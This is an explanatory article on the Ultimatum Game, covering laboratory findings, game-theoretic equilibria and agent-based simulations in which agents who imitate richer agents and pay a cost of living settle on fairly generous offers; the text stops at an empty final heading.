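# How imitation and random pairing produce fair sharing in simulations of the Ultimatum Game

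## The Ultimatum Game and how people play it

The Ultimatum Game is a bargaining game for two players. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the responder accepts, the players divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither receives anything. There is no haggling and no second round.

Players who care only about their own money should settle on a very small offer, since the responder does better with a little than with nothing. But people usually offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and they often reject low offers even though rejecting costs them money. Some attempts to explain this use simulations in which players, called agents, meet at random, divide sums and imitate others who have earned more. The researcher records which ways of sharing become common. To judge such a simulation, one needs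 to know what game theory implies about the game and how people play it in the laboratory.

### The 1982 experiment

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment with the game. According to *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), Werner Güth received 1,000 German marks for experiments from a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists in September 1977, his first month as a professor in Cologne. Bargaining experiments at the time usually let people talk freely face to face, so attraction, trust or prior acquaintance could affect the outcome. To limit these influences, Güth chose the simplest bargaining situation that still had a strategic element, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

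The participants divided sums of between 4 and 10 marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, give the main figures. Seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half, and the average offer was 37 percent. When the participants played again a week later, only two proposers offered half, and the average fell to 32 percent. Experience had moved the proposers some way toward the self-interested prediction, but responders rejected five of the 21 offers, leaving those proposers with nothing.

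The same paper contains a less well-known game, which Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) describe in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. One player sorts five black and nine white chips into two piles, and the other picks a pile. Every chip is worth 2 to the sorter. To the picker, a black chip is worth 2 and a white chip 1. If both players are self-interested, the sorter separates the colours, the picker takes the black pile for 10, and the sorter earns 18 from the white pile. Taking the white pile instead would lower the picker's earnings by 1 and the sorter's by 8. The picker can therefore punish the sorter by giving up very little, as a responder does by rejecting a small offer. Yet play was much closer to the self-interested prediction than in the Ultimatum Game. Van Damme and colleagues suggest that players of the Ultimatum Game see at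 once that the predicted division is unfair, whereas players of the chip game have to calculate to find out.

### Strategies and equilibria

A complete plan for playing the Ultimatum Game consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The offer, *p*, is the share of the sum that a player offers when proposing. The rejection threshold, *q*, is the smallest share that the player accepts when responding; many papers call it the minimal acceptable offer. When a proposer with offer *p* meets a responder with threshold *q*, the responder accepts if *p* ≥ *q*, so the proposer keeps 1 − *p* and the responder gets *p*. If *p* is smaller than *q*, both get nothing.

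A player who may have either role needs both an offer to make as proposer and a minimum share to accept as responder. Suppose Ana's strategy is (0.4, 0.3) and Ben's is (0.2, 0.1). When Ana proposes, she offers 40 percent, Ben accepts, and she keeps 60 percent. When Ben proposes, he offers 20 percent, Ana refuses because her minimum is 30 percent, and neither earns anything.

Writing a strategy as a pair (*p*, *q*) assumes that anyone who accepts a given share also accepts every larger one. Most people do. Güth and Kocher mention a small but consistent number of responders who refuse offers of more than half, and no such pair can represent them.

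Now take a sum of 10 euros which the players can divide only in whole euros. Backward induction means working out the last decision first and then stepping back to the one before it. The last decision belongs to the responder. Faced with an offer of 1, a responder who wants only money compares 1 with 0 and accepts, and the same comparison favours accepting 2, 3 or any other positive amount. The proposer can foresee this. An offer of 5 would leave the proposer 5 and an offer of 2 would leave 8, but an offer of 1 leaves 9 and the responder will take it. So the proposer offers 1. (An offer of 0 is a borderline case, because the responder then gets nothing either way and has no reason to prefer one answer to the other.)

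This reasoning singles out one division, but the Nash equilibrium, a weaker and more widely used notion, allows more than one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the proposer offers 5 and the responder's threshold is also 5. If the proposer cuts the offer to 4, the responder refuses and the proposer gets nothing instead of 5. If the proposer raises it to 6, the responder accepts and the proposer keeps 4 instead of 5. The responder cannot gain either, since a threshold of 3 still brings in 5 and a threshold of 6 brings in nothing. The equal split is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

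The same argument applies to thresholds other than 5. If the responder insists on 8, the proposer's best offer is 8, which leaves 2 for the proposer, and if the threshold is 1, the best offer is 1. Every division of the sum is a Nash equilibrium as long as the offer equals the threshold (*p* = *q*).

Equilibria with larger offers depend on a threat that the responder would lose money by carrying out. A responder with a threshold of 5 is in effect threatening to refuse 4, which would cost 4 euros. As long as the proposer offers 5, the responder never has to carry out the threat. The game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter notion, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, to exclude such cases. It is a Nash equilibrium that contains no threat a self-interested player would refuse to carry out. In the Ultimatum Game, the only such equilibrium is the one in which the proposer makes the smallest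 offer and the responder accepts it.

Comparing the thresholds directly gives the same result. Whatever the proposer offers, a threshold of 1 earns the responder at least as much as a threshold of 5. It earns more if the offer is between 1 and 4, and the same if the offer is 5 or higher. This tie matters in a population. As long as everybody offers half, a player who would refuse 4 earns as much as a player who would take 1, so imitating successful players favors neither threshold.

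### Offers and rejections in the laboratory

Hundreds of experiments have followed the 1982 experiment. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum and responders rejected 16.2 percent of the offers. Rejection rates varied much more between experiments than offers did, and average behaviour also differs between some societies.

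Small stakes may make it easier to reject an offer out of pride. The median sum in these experiments was 10 dollars, and one responder in the 1982 experiment gave up only 1.20 marks out of 4 by rejecting an offer. But some researchers have used sums worth a substantial part of a year's income. Oosterbeek and colleagues measured each sum against national income per head and found that going from the smallest to the largest lowered the share offered by less than six percentage points. Larger sums made responders less willing to reject, but the share offered still mattered a great deal. Increasing the sum by about 48 percent reduced rejections only as much as raising the share by one percentage point.

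Other data are similar. Of the 875 offers from several countries in Falk's slides, 71 percent were between 0.4 and 0.5, and fewer than 4 percent were below 0.2. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, examined both single rounds and ten-round play. In 310 first-round plays, before anyone could learn from playing, offers averaged about 44 percent, and responders accepted 81 percent of the time. Güth and Kocher add that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, but that acceptance quickly approaches zero for offers below 20 percent.

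Falk summarises two experiments that bear on whether proposers offer this much out of generosity or fear of refusal. Forsythe and colleagues (1994) compared the Ultimatum Game with the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse the proposer's division. With real money, the most common offer in the dictator game was zero, though some people still gave half. Bolton and Zwick (1995) used an impunity game, where a responder who refuses loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that self-interest predicts. Some people give without being forced to, but the high offers in the Ultimatum Game depend heavily on responders being able to reject the whole division, so any explanation of those offers must also account for rejection thresholds.

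### Measuring a threshold

Thresholds are harder to observe than offers. In the usual form of the experiment, the responder answers one real offer, so the experimenter learns only whether the responder's threshold is above that offer. If a player accepts 4 out of 10, for example, their threshold could be anything up to 4. Since most proposers offer around half, most responders accept, and the experimenter never learns the lowest offer they would have accepted.

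The strategy method avoids this problem by having responders decide before they know the offer. They either mark each possible offer as acceptable or not, or name a cutoff below which they refuse everything. The experimenter then compares their answer with an actual offer and pays both players accordingly. All the strategy-method studies in the collection of Oosterbeek and colleagues used a cutoff, which is the same as a simulated agent's *q*. A simulated agent is therefore closer to a participant in a strategy-method experiment than to someone who responds after seeing an offer.

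The two procedures give different results. Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher under the strategy method, after controlling for the share offered and the size of the sum. Offers were also somewhat higher. They take this as support for an older suggestion that stating a rule in advance makes people give more weight to fairness. People may also find it easier to refuse a hypothetical 2 euros than 2 euros that somebody has just offered. Either way, thresholds from the strategy method probably overstate the minimum people insist on when they face a real offer, so a model that reproduces them exactly may have thresholds slightly too high for ordinary play.

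### The gap between offers and thresholds

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Schank and Miller (2026) used several meta-analyses to compile a fuller set of figures for models to match. The table compares their figures with the subgame-perfect equilibrium for a game in which players divide the sum in tenths.

| Quantity | People | Smallest offer, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean offer (*p*) | 0.415 | 0.1 |
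| Mean rejection threshold (*q*) | 0.271 | 0.1 |
| Offer-threshold gap | 0.144 | 0 |
| Rejection rate | 16% | 0% |
| Most common offer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Offers at or below 0.1 | under 4% | 100% |

Schank and Miller point out that most evolutionary models of the game aim to explain the high mean offer and leave the other patterns aside. Matching the mean offer alone is a weak test of a model, because every division is a Nash equilibrium and an average offer of 0.4 could mean that people have settled on one of the more generous ones. The gap of 0.144 between offer and threshold rules out at least the simple form of that explanation, because the two are equal in any Nash equilibrium where the players reach agreement.

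Schank and Miller find the gap puzzling because stingier proposers should be able to exploit it. If every responder had a threshold of 0.271, a proposer could offer exactly that, and responders would always accept, leaving the proposer with 0.729 of the sum instead of 0.585. Others would notice the higher earnings and copy the lower offer, and the gap would close.

Responders differ, though, which somewhat weakens the argument. A proposer does not know the responder's threshold and has to weigh a larger share against a larger risk of refusal. Schank and Miller report that rejection rates fall roughly linearly as offers rise, from very high for the lowest offers to very low at one half. If, for simplicity, responders always reject an offer of 0 and always accept an offer of 0.5, with a straight line in between, then an offer of *p* is accepted with probability 2*p* and earns the proposer 2*p*(1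 − *p*) on average. That average is 0.18 for an offer of 0.1, 0.42 for 0.3, 0.48 for 0.4 and 0.50 for an equal split, so a proposer who wanted only money would offer half. Güth and Kocher cite a similar conclusion from actual rejection rates, under which an offer of either 40 percent or half earns the most.

The same straight line implies an average threshold of 0.25 and, with a mean offer of 0.415, a rejection rate of about 17 percent. Both are close to the observed values. The averages in the table are therefore reasonably consistent with each other, and it is not foolish for proposers to offer more than the average threshold.

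Proposers have good reason to offer a lot as long as many responders would refuse less, but this leaves unexplained why responders' thresholds stay high. In a single game with a stranger, a responder who refuses a positive offer always loses money. Someone who accepts everything earns at least as much in every encounter, and more whenever an offer is low. If people copy those who earn more, thresholds should drift downward, which makes lower offers profitable. The population should end up near the smallest offer, with almost no gap between offers and thresholds.

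The two kinds of mistake differ greatly in cost, however. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) illustrate this in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* with a sum of 10 euros. A responder who refuses an offer of 1 loses 1 euro. A proposer who offers 1 to someone who would have accepted 2 loses the 8 euros the proposer would have kept. Proposers thus have a strong incentive to avoid rejection, while a responder who is too demanding loses little. This could slow the downward drift of thresholds and keep offers above them. It does not make rejection profitable, and whether it can produce offers, and gaps between offers and thresholds, as large as those seen in people depends on how quickly strategies change and how much variety remains in the population.

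### From equilibria to populations

Equilibrium analysis describes states in which no player has a reason to change, but not how players reach them. If players divide the sum in tenths, each of the eleven possible divisions, from nothing for the responder to everything, is a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection narrows the choice by assuming that players reason correctly backwards from the end of the game. It does not describe players who have never thought about the game and merely copy what seemed to work for somebody else.

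An agent-based model is a simulation that follows many individuals, each with its own strategy, and records the combined results of their interactions. The researcher gives every agent a pair (*p*, *q*), often at random, and lets the agents play and revise their strategies over many rounds. The population may settle near one of the eleven divisions, move from one to another, or remain in a state that is not an equilibrium, with offers well above thresholds and a low but steady rate of rejections. Researchers can then compare the population's average offer, rejections and gap with the human figures. Mercuur and colleagues, for instance, check whether their agents' averages fall inside the 95 percent confidence intervals of the human data.

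Simulations mainly help explain which of the many possible equilibria a population reaches, and how it gets there. The route can matter a good deal. If low offers die out early in a run, agents with high thresholds never have to refuse anything, so they earn as much as everyone else and can remain in the population indefinitely. If low offers stay common, responders give up some payoff each time they refuse, so agents copy their more accepting neighbours and the thresholds come down first.

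## One round of a simulation: pairing, payoffs and imitation

In a round of these simulations, agents first meet and divide sums of money, then compare earnings and change their strategies. Models differ in the details of both steps, and some of these differences affect which offer a population ends up with.

### Meeting and dividing

Under random pairing, the program picks a random partner for each agent and randomly makes one of the two the proposer. It then compares the proposer's *p* with the responder's *q* and assigns each a payoff according to the rules of the game. *Imitation of Success Leads to Cost of Living Mediated Fairness* (Chen, Belmonte and Griffin, 2021) uses this procedure with 50 to 300 agents.

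Other models remove chance from the pairing. In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, by Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, each of 100 agents plays all the others, and an agent's payoff is its average over these encounters. Akdeniz and van Veelen, who rebuilt the model, count 198 games per agent in each generation, since each agent plays both roles with each of its 99 partners.

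When two agents meet once in each role and both accept, an agent that offers *p* earns 1 − *p* plus the other's offer. If only its own offer is accepted, it earns 1 − *p*. If only the other's offer is accepted, it earns that offer, and if both are rejected, it earns nothing. When both offers are accepted, the agent with the lower offer earns more, by twice the difference between the two offers. A higher offer therefore benefits an agent in such an encounter only if it prevents a rejection.

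Assigning roles at random leaves these amounts unchanged on average but makes individual results less predictable. *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited* (Iranzo, Román and Sánchez, 2011) compares the two arrangements for agents who meet each neighbour twice. With random roles, an agent has a one in four chance of proposing both times and the same chance of never proposing.

Small errors matter when offers lie very close to thresholds. In one version of their model, Iranzo and colleagues require each agent's offer to equal its own threshold. Two identical agents then accept each other's offers and earn 1 each from a pair of games. But if copying adds a random error of at most 0.001, one of the two offers falls just short of the other agent's threshold, and expected earnings drop to one half.

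### What a strategy earns on average

In a well-mixed population, where any agent can meet any other, the expected payoff of a strategy depends on how offers and thresholds are distributed among the others. For one game with random roles it is

expected payoff of (*p*, *q*) = ½ × [(1 − *p*) × *F*(*p*) + *G*(*q*)]

where *F*(*p*) is the fraction of other agents whose threshold is at most *p*. To find *G*(*q*), add up all the other agents' offers that are at least *q* and divide by the number of other agents. The factor ½ is there because an agent proposes in half of its games. An agent's offer affects only the first term and its threshold only the second.

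Most simulations start with offers and thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case *F*(*p*) is simply *p*, and the formula becomes

½ × [*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*²)/2]

Chen and colleagues derive this expression and find that it is largest for an offer of one half and a threshold of zero. Such an agent earns 0.375 per game. The average agent earns 0.25, because half of all randomly chosen offers fall below the responder's threshold.

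The self-interested strategy (0, 0) also earns 0.25, because it accepts every offer but almost nobody accepts its own. Iranzo and colleagues point out that the strategy game theory recommends is thus only average at the start, and many others do better. It soon falls below average. If imitation has narrowed offers and thresholds to the range between 0 and ½, it earns 0.125 per game while the population average is still 0.25.

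The formula also shows that an agent's mistakes as a proposer lower its payoff more than its mistakes as a responder. In the starting population, an offer that differs from one half by *d* lowers an agent's payoff by *d*²/2 per game, and a threshold *d* above zero lowers it by half as much, *d*²/4. A threshold of 0.3 lowers it by only 0.0225 per game.

These figures hold only for the starting population. As thresholds fall, so does the best offer.

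### Rules of imitation

After the games, agents compare their earnings and revise their strategies. Chen and colleagues use a rule in which each agent moves toward everyone richer than itself, and most strongly toward those who are richest. They took it from Griffin, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus and Information Cascades in Game-Theoretic Imitation Dynamics*, who developed it for players on a network. If *W* is an agent's wealth and *W*ⱼ that of a richer agent *j*, then

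new *p* = *p* + *a* × Σ *k*ⱼ(*p*ⱼ − *p*), with *k*ⱼ = (*W*ⱼ − *W*) / Σ(*W*ₕ − *W*)

Both sums run over the richer agents only, and *q* changes in the same way with the same weights. The learning rate *a* determines how far the agent moves. Griffin and colleagues keep it between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues in effect set it to 1 in their main simulations, so an agent replaces its strategy with a weighted average of the richer agents' strategies. In that case, because the weights always add up to one, the second-richest agent copies the richest completely, however small the difference in their wealth. Each agent needs information on the wealth, offer and threshold of every richer agent.

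A less demanding rule involves only one other agent. An agent picks someone at random and copies that agent's whole strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[*s*(own payoff − other's payoff)])

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call this expression the Fermi function, after its use in statistical physics. If the two agents have earned the same, the probability of copying is one half. The selection strength *s* sets how much earnings affect this probability. At *s* = 0, the probability is one half whatever the agents have earned, and at very large values an agent always copies a richer agent and never a poorer one. In between, it sometimes adopts a strategy that has earned less than its own.

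Many models use this rule, with very different values of *s*. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, use a noise level that corresponds to *s* = 10. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, set *s* to 2,000 for one group of simulations. At that value, even a payoff difference of 0.005 makes copying practically certain.

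Iranzo and colleagues use a related rule called proportional imitation. An agent picks one neighbour at random and copies it only if the neighbour has earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. In very large populations, this rule leads to the replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads at a rate that depends on how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

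Iranzo and colleagues also study a deterministic rule, in which each agent copies the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour has earned more than the agent itself. The rule depends on who earned most, but not on by how much. In a well-mixed population everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, so if one agent has earned more than all the others, the whole population has that agent's strategy after a single update.

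Rand and colleagues borrow their rule from biology. The program removes one agent at random and replaces it with a copy of an agent drawn from the population, where agent *i* has a chance of

exp(*w* × payoff of *i*) / Σ exp(*w* × payoff of *j*)

Here *w* is the selection strength, and the sum runs over all agents. If an agent used these exponential weights to choose between keeping its own strategy and copying that of one particular other agent, its probability of copying would be given by the Fermi function with *s* = *w*. Under the birth-death rule, however, an agent with high earnings is as likely to lose its strategy as one with low earnings.

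If we interpret the agents as organisms that inherit their strategies, the birth-death rule doesn't require them to observe anything, because successful parents have more offspring. If we interpret them as people learning from each other, each person needs a rough idea of how everyone is doing.

If these rules are interpreted as social learning, they all assume that an agent can see another's threshold. This is a strong assumption, since thresholds are hard to observe even in the laboratory. Rand and colleagues partly account for this difficulty by interpreting some mutations as confusion about what the other player was doing.

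### Four agents, two rounds

An invented example shows how payoffs and imitation work together. Each of four agents plays every other agent once in each role, for six games each. The last column shows what each agent would have earned if nobody had refused an offer.

| Agent | (*p*, *q*) | Earned as proposer | Earned as responder | Total | Total without rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.25) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
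| B | (0.3, 0.1) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| C | (0.2, 0.35) | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| D | (0.4, 0.15) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Responders refuse two of the twelve offers. A turns down C's offer of 0.2, and C turns down B's offer of 0.3. D earns the most, because its offer of 0.4 is the lowest that all the others accept. Everyone also accepts A's offer of 0.5, but it gives away more than necessary. If no offers had been refused, C, the stingiest proposer, would have earned the most, and A, the most generous, the least. Early rejections therefore favor offers just high enough to satisfy most responders. By refusing, A gives up 0.2 and C gives up 0.3, and neither gains anything in return.

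The agents now imitate, using the averaging rule with a learning rate of 1. Only D has a higher payoff than B and C, so both adopt D's strategy, (0.4, 0.15). A's payoff is 0.3 below B's and C's and 0.6 below D's, so A gives them weights of ¼, ¼ and ½. A's new offer is ¼ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.325, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.1875. D has the highest payoff, so it keeps its strategy.

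If the agents had copied the best agent in the first update, all four would now play (0.4, 0.15) and their strategies would stop changing. Under the Fermi rule with *s* = 1, A would have about a 65 percent chance of copying D if it picked D, and D would have a 35 percent chance of copying A if it picked A. With *s* = 10, A would almost certainly copy D if it picked D.

These percentages depend on how the model counts earnings. With *s* = 10, A has a 99.8 percent chance of copying D if the agents compare totals, but only 73 percent if they compare averages per game, because the difference in earnings shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) gives the general rule that multiplying all payoffs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the selection strength by that factor. Values of *s* or *w* from different models are therefore comparable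 only if the models add up payoffs in the same way. The averaging rule does not have this problem, since its weights are ratios.

In the second round of the example, every offer is at least 0.325 and no threshold is above 0.1875, so every offer is accepted. Without the rejections that put D ahead in the first round, a lower offer now earns more. A makes the lowest offer and earns the most, 3.225 against 2.925 for each of the others.

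### Recent payoff and accumulated wealth

Whom the agents imitate depends on how they measure success. If they look only at the last round, A earned the most, and B, C and D all move to (0.325, 0.1875). If they look at total wealth, D still leads with 5.725, against 5.425 for each of the others, so the others adopt D's strategy and the population settles on (0.4, 0.15). With the same agents, games and imitation rule, the agents end up offering 32.5 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

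An agent's wealth includes its payoffs from the early rounds, when rejections were common. D gained a lead of 0.6 in the first round, and A recovered only 0.3 of it in the second. With one more round before the next update, A would have drawn level, and with two it would have moved ahead. Early rejections therefore protect a higher offer only if agents imitate often enough for the population to settle before those making lower offers catch up in wealth.

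Some simulations compare agents' current payoffs, and others compare their savings. Iranzo and colleagues use current payoffs and reset them to zero after each step, so their agents have no memory. Griffin and colleagues also compare current payoffs. Chen and colleagues keep the averaging rule but replace current payoffs with savings, from which they deduct a cost of living every round.

One can also choose something in between. In a model of a different game, *A memory-based spatial evolutionary game* (2024) counts the latest payoff in full and multiplies earlier ones by a decay factor once for every round that has passed. For the four agents, a factor of 0 counts only the last round and a factor of 1 gives total wealth. D stays in the lead if the factor is above one half, A draws level at exactly one half, and A overtakes D below that.

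Memory matters even more under random pairing, where an agent plays only about one game per round and may owe its earnings to luck. Suppose in the first round A proposes to D and C proposes to B. A and D get 0.5 each, B gets 0.2, and C gets 0.8 because it happened to meet one of the two agents that would accept its low offer. C had no such advantage when everybody played everybody. Accumulated wealth would even out this kind of luck over many rounds, but it can't do so after only one.

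If the agents copy the best, they all adopt C's strategy, (0.2, 0.35). Everyone then offers 20 percent and insists on at least 35, so nobody earns anything. Because all earn the same, nobody imitates anyone else, and the strategies stop changing. The averaging rule leads to the same result one round later. Such accidents are especially likely with only four agents. In a population of a hundred or more, many agents with different strategies do well in the first round, and the averaging rule blends their strategies.

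### The limits of imitation

Under all these rules, imitation stops once all agents have the same strategy, even if that strategy is to refuse everything. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of such models, calls imitation "non-innovative" because an agent can copy only a strategy that somebody already plays. In any uniform population whose offer is at least as high as its threshold, each agent earns half the sum per game on average, so a population that shares equally is no richer than one with tiny offers.

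The averaging rule allows slightly more novelty. A's second strategy, (0.325, 0.1875), was new, but it lay between strategies that other agents already had. Griffin and colleagues prove that strategies under this rule never leave the region spanned by the starting ones. In the example, offers must stay between 0.2 and 0.5, and thresholds between 0.1 and 0.35. They also show that if the ranking of the agents stays the same and everybody follows the leader, directly or through others, all strategies converge on the leader's. According to Chen and colleagues, such a leader readily emerges when agents compare savings.

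A simulation that starts with offers spread from 0 to 1 includes some very low ones, but these can disappear before they become profitable. Iranzo and colleagues, whose agents play only with their neighbours, saw strategies close to (0, 0) vanish within the first few steps, even in populations of 1,600. By the time thresholds had fallen far enough for tiny offers to succeed, no agents were making them. Only copying errors or another source of new strategies could bring such offers back.

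## Imitating the wealthy under random pairing

In Chen and colleagues' model, agents meet at random, save what they earn, pay a cost of living every round and copy agents who have saved more. The populations that survive settle on offers between roughly a quarter and a half of the sum, far above the smallest possible offer. The agents have no neighbourhoods or reputations, so any sharing must come from imitation, chance meetings and the risk of running out of savings.

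### What happens in a round

Each agent has an offer *p*, a threshold *q* and savings. At the start, the program draws every *p* and *q* uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and sets each agent's savings to 1, the value of one whole sum.

In each round, the agents play in random pairs and add their earnings to their savings. Every agent then pays the same cost of living, *k*, measured as a fraction of the sum. Agents whose savings reach zero die. If nobody has any savings left, the population has collapsed and the run ends.

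The survivors then imitate, using the averaging rule with a learning rate of 1. If some agents have died, survivors reproduce until the population is back to its original size, and an agent with twice the savings is twice as likely to become a parent. Chen and colleagues do not specify what a newborn inherits. They describe this step as the fittest reproducing more often, so a child presumably inherits its parent's strategy, but its starting savings are unclear.

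### Who can afford to live

If everybody accepts, the average agent earns ½ per round whatever the offer is, so its savings change by ½ − *k*. Refusals can only lower this, so average savings fall in every round if *k* is greater than ½. At *k* = 0.6, for example, the average agent loses at least 0.1 per round and uses up its initial savings within ten rounds. If a population's common threshold is above its common offer, nobody earns anything, and the population collapses at any positive cost of living.

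If *k* is below ½, a population can support itself once its members accept each other's offers, but at the start they refuse half of those offers. The table gives the expected change in an agent's savings per round. The best starting strategy is to offer one half and accept everything.

| Cost of living *k* | Average agent at the start | Best strategy at the start | Average agent when all offers are accepted |
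|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.15 | +0.275 | +0.4 |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | +0.075 | +0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.35 | −0.225 | −0.1 |

At *k* = 0.4, even the best strategy loses money at first, although a settled population would make a profit. At the average starting loss of 0.15 per round, savings of 1 last fewer than seven rounds. Survival depends on whether enough agents adopt compatible offers and thresholds before their savings run out.

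### Why one half is the best first offer

Subtracting the cost of living from the expected payoff in a population with evenly spread offers and thresholds gives a strategy's expected gain in the first round:

½*p*(1 − *p*) + ¼(1 − *q*²) − *k*

The cost of living lowers the result for everybody by the same amount and has no effect on which strategy is best.

An offer of one half does best here because it best balances the share the proposer keeps against the chance of acceptance, not because it is fair. An agent that lowers its offer from 0.5 to 0.4 keeps 60 percent instead of 50 when the responder accepts, but only 40 percent of responders accept instead of 50, so it earns 0.24 per proposal instead of 0.25. An offer of 0.2 earns only 0.16.

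The formula also implies that the first round of imitation lowers the average threshold but leaves the average offer unchanged. Half of all games end in rejection, so half of the agents have earned nothing. The averaging rule makes each of them copy the successful agents in proportion to what those agents earned. Offers equally far above and below one half earn the same, so the average offer they copy is one half, as it was before anyone had played. The average threshold they copy is 5/12, or about 0.42, compared with 0.5 at the start.

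Luck strongly affects who is richest after one round. When 150 agents play 75 games, about seven responders can be expected to earn more than 0.9 because they happened to receive offers that high. The expected number of proposers who earn that much is only about 0.4, since responders rarely accept offers below 0.1. Most of the richest agents therefore owe their wealth to another agent's generosity. The other agents still copy the offers these agents make, which could be of any size.

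### Where the populations settle

In the main simulations of their 2020 preprint, Chen and colleagues used 150 agents and 300 rounds, with 100 runs for each cost of living from 0.05 to 0.5. Over all these settings, the mean offer was 0.43 and the mean threshold was 0.20.

Offers fell as the cost of living rose, while thresholds hardly changed. The table shows the range of the middle 90 percent of runs at two costs of living, next to the range Chen and colleagues estimated from a simplified calculation.

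| | Simulated offers | Estimated offers | Simulated thresholds | Estimated thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.1 | 0.42–0.54 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.15–0.31 | 0–0.33 |
| *k* = 0.4 | 0.28–0.41 | 0.25–0.41 | 0.13–0.28 | 0–0.26 |

The estimates come from following an imaginary test agent with a given offer and threshold through a changing population and adding up its expected savings. This was repeated for many strategies, and the richest 5 percent were kept, on the assumption that other agents would be most likely to copy them. The estimated offers are lower at *k* = 0.4 than at *k* = 0.1, as in the simulations.

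This support is weaker than it may seem, because Chen and colleagues fitted statistical distributions to the simulated populations to determine which offers and thresholds the test agent would meet at each point. The calculation shows that the strategies that spread were also profitable in those populations, but it can't predict from the rules alone where a population will end up. Chen and colleagues stress this dependence and leave replacing the fitted distributions to future work.

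The estimated thresholds go down to zero, but the simulated ones do not. Averaging is one likely reason. If the richest agents have thresholds anywhere between 0 and 0.33, the average of several will be close to the middle of that range and almost never zero.

A moderate threshold also reduces earnings by little compared with the effects of luck. At the start, an agent with a threshold of 0.2 loses 0.01 per round because of it. The earnings of an agent that offers half and accepts everything have a standard deviation of about 0.3 per game. If the population stayed the same for 80 rounds, the threshold would reduce the agent's savings by 0.8, while chance would typically move them up or down by about 2.7. Because low offers actually become rarer over time, the loss is even smaller. Agents with moderate thresholds can easily be among the richest, and once nobody makes low offers, imitation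 no longer tends to lower thresholds.

According to Chen and colleagues, the agents take roughly 80 rounds to reach a state in which most games succeed. They use this figure to explain the savings at the end of a run. If half of the offers fail during the first 80 rounds and all succeed during the remaining 220, an agent earns 130 in total, as much as it would in 260 rounds without rejections. They therefore estimate average final savings of 260(½ − *k*), which fits the simulated savings well.

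But the formula subtracts the cost of living for only 260 of the 300 rounds. If agents pay it in every round, as the rules require, their savings should be about 130 − 300*k*, leaving aside the initial 1. The difference is only 4 at *k* = 0.1, but at *k* = 0.4 the formula gives 26 instead of 10. Death and replacement may offset some of this difference, since the poorest agents drop out of the average and newborns may bring savings of their own. The populations may also settle sooner when the cost of living is high, since at *k* = 0.4 a population losing 0.15 per agent per round would be bankrupt long before 80 rounds had passed.

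### How the cost of living lowers offers

It is not obvious why the cost of living should affect the offer, because imitation depends on differences in savings, and a cost that everybody pays cancels out. An agent that has earned 3 more than another is 3 richer whether both have paid 0.1 per round or 0.4. As long as nobody dies, the same sequence of games leads to the same strategies at any *k*.

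The cost of living must therefore have its effect by killing agents. An agent that begins with savings of 1 and earns nothing dies in the tenth round at *k* = 0.1 and in the third at *k* = 0.4. If each game had a one-half chance of failing, as it does for the average starting agent, about one agent in eight would fail in all of its first three games, but only about one in a thousand would fail in all of its first ten. A high cost of living removes many agents in the early rounds, when strategies still differ most.

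Agents with high thresholds are especially likely to die, since they turn down much of what others offer them. As they disappear, lower offers are rejected less often, and a proposer who offers 0.35 starts to do better than one who offers half. This would explain why offers fall as the cost of living rises, though Chen and colleagues do not test this step separately. The explanation fits the final thresholds less well, since they are only slightly lower at *k* = 0.4 than at *k* = 0.1. The timing could matter more than the final level, if a high cost of living removes demanding responders while agents who make low offers are still present to benefit.

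Chen and colleagues ran a variant without reproduction, in which dead agents were not replaced, and discarded the runs in which the population collapsed. Offers still fell as the cost of living rose, which is some evidence that the effect does not require rich agents to have more children.

They also varied the speed of imitation by replacing the round-by-round updates with differential equations, in which agents adjust continuously while they play. They tried different starting savings and population sizes, and programmed the model in two languages to check for errors. Offers declined with the cost of living in every version. A straight line fitted to the average offers had an adjusted *r*² of 0.95, so it accounted for nearly all of their variation between costs of living, though single runs varied much more.

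Thresholds changed less consistently, falling slightly with the cost of living in the round-by-round simulations but rising in the continuous versions. Both trends were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that the combined trend, a slight rise, may disappear with larger samples. It is therefore unclear whether a higher cost of living makes responders in the model more or less demanding.

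### One norm in each run

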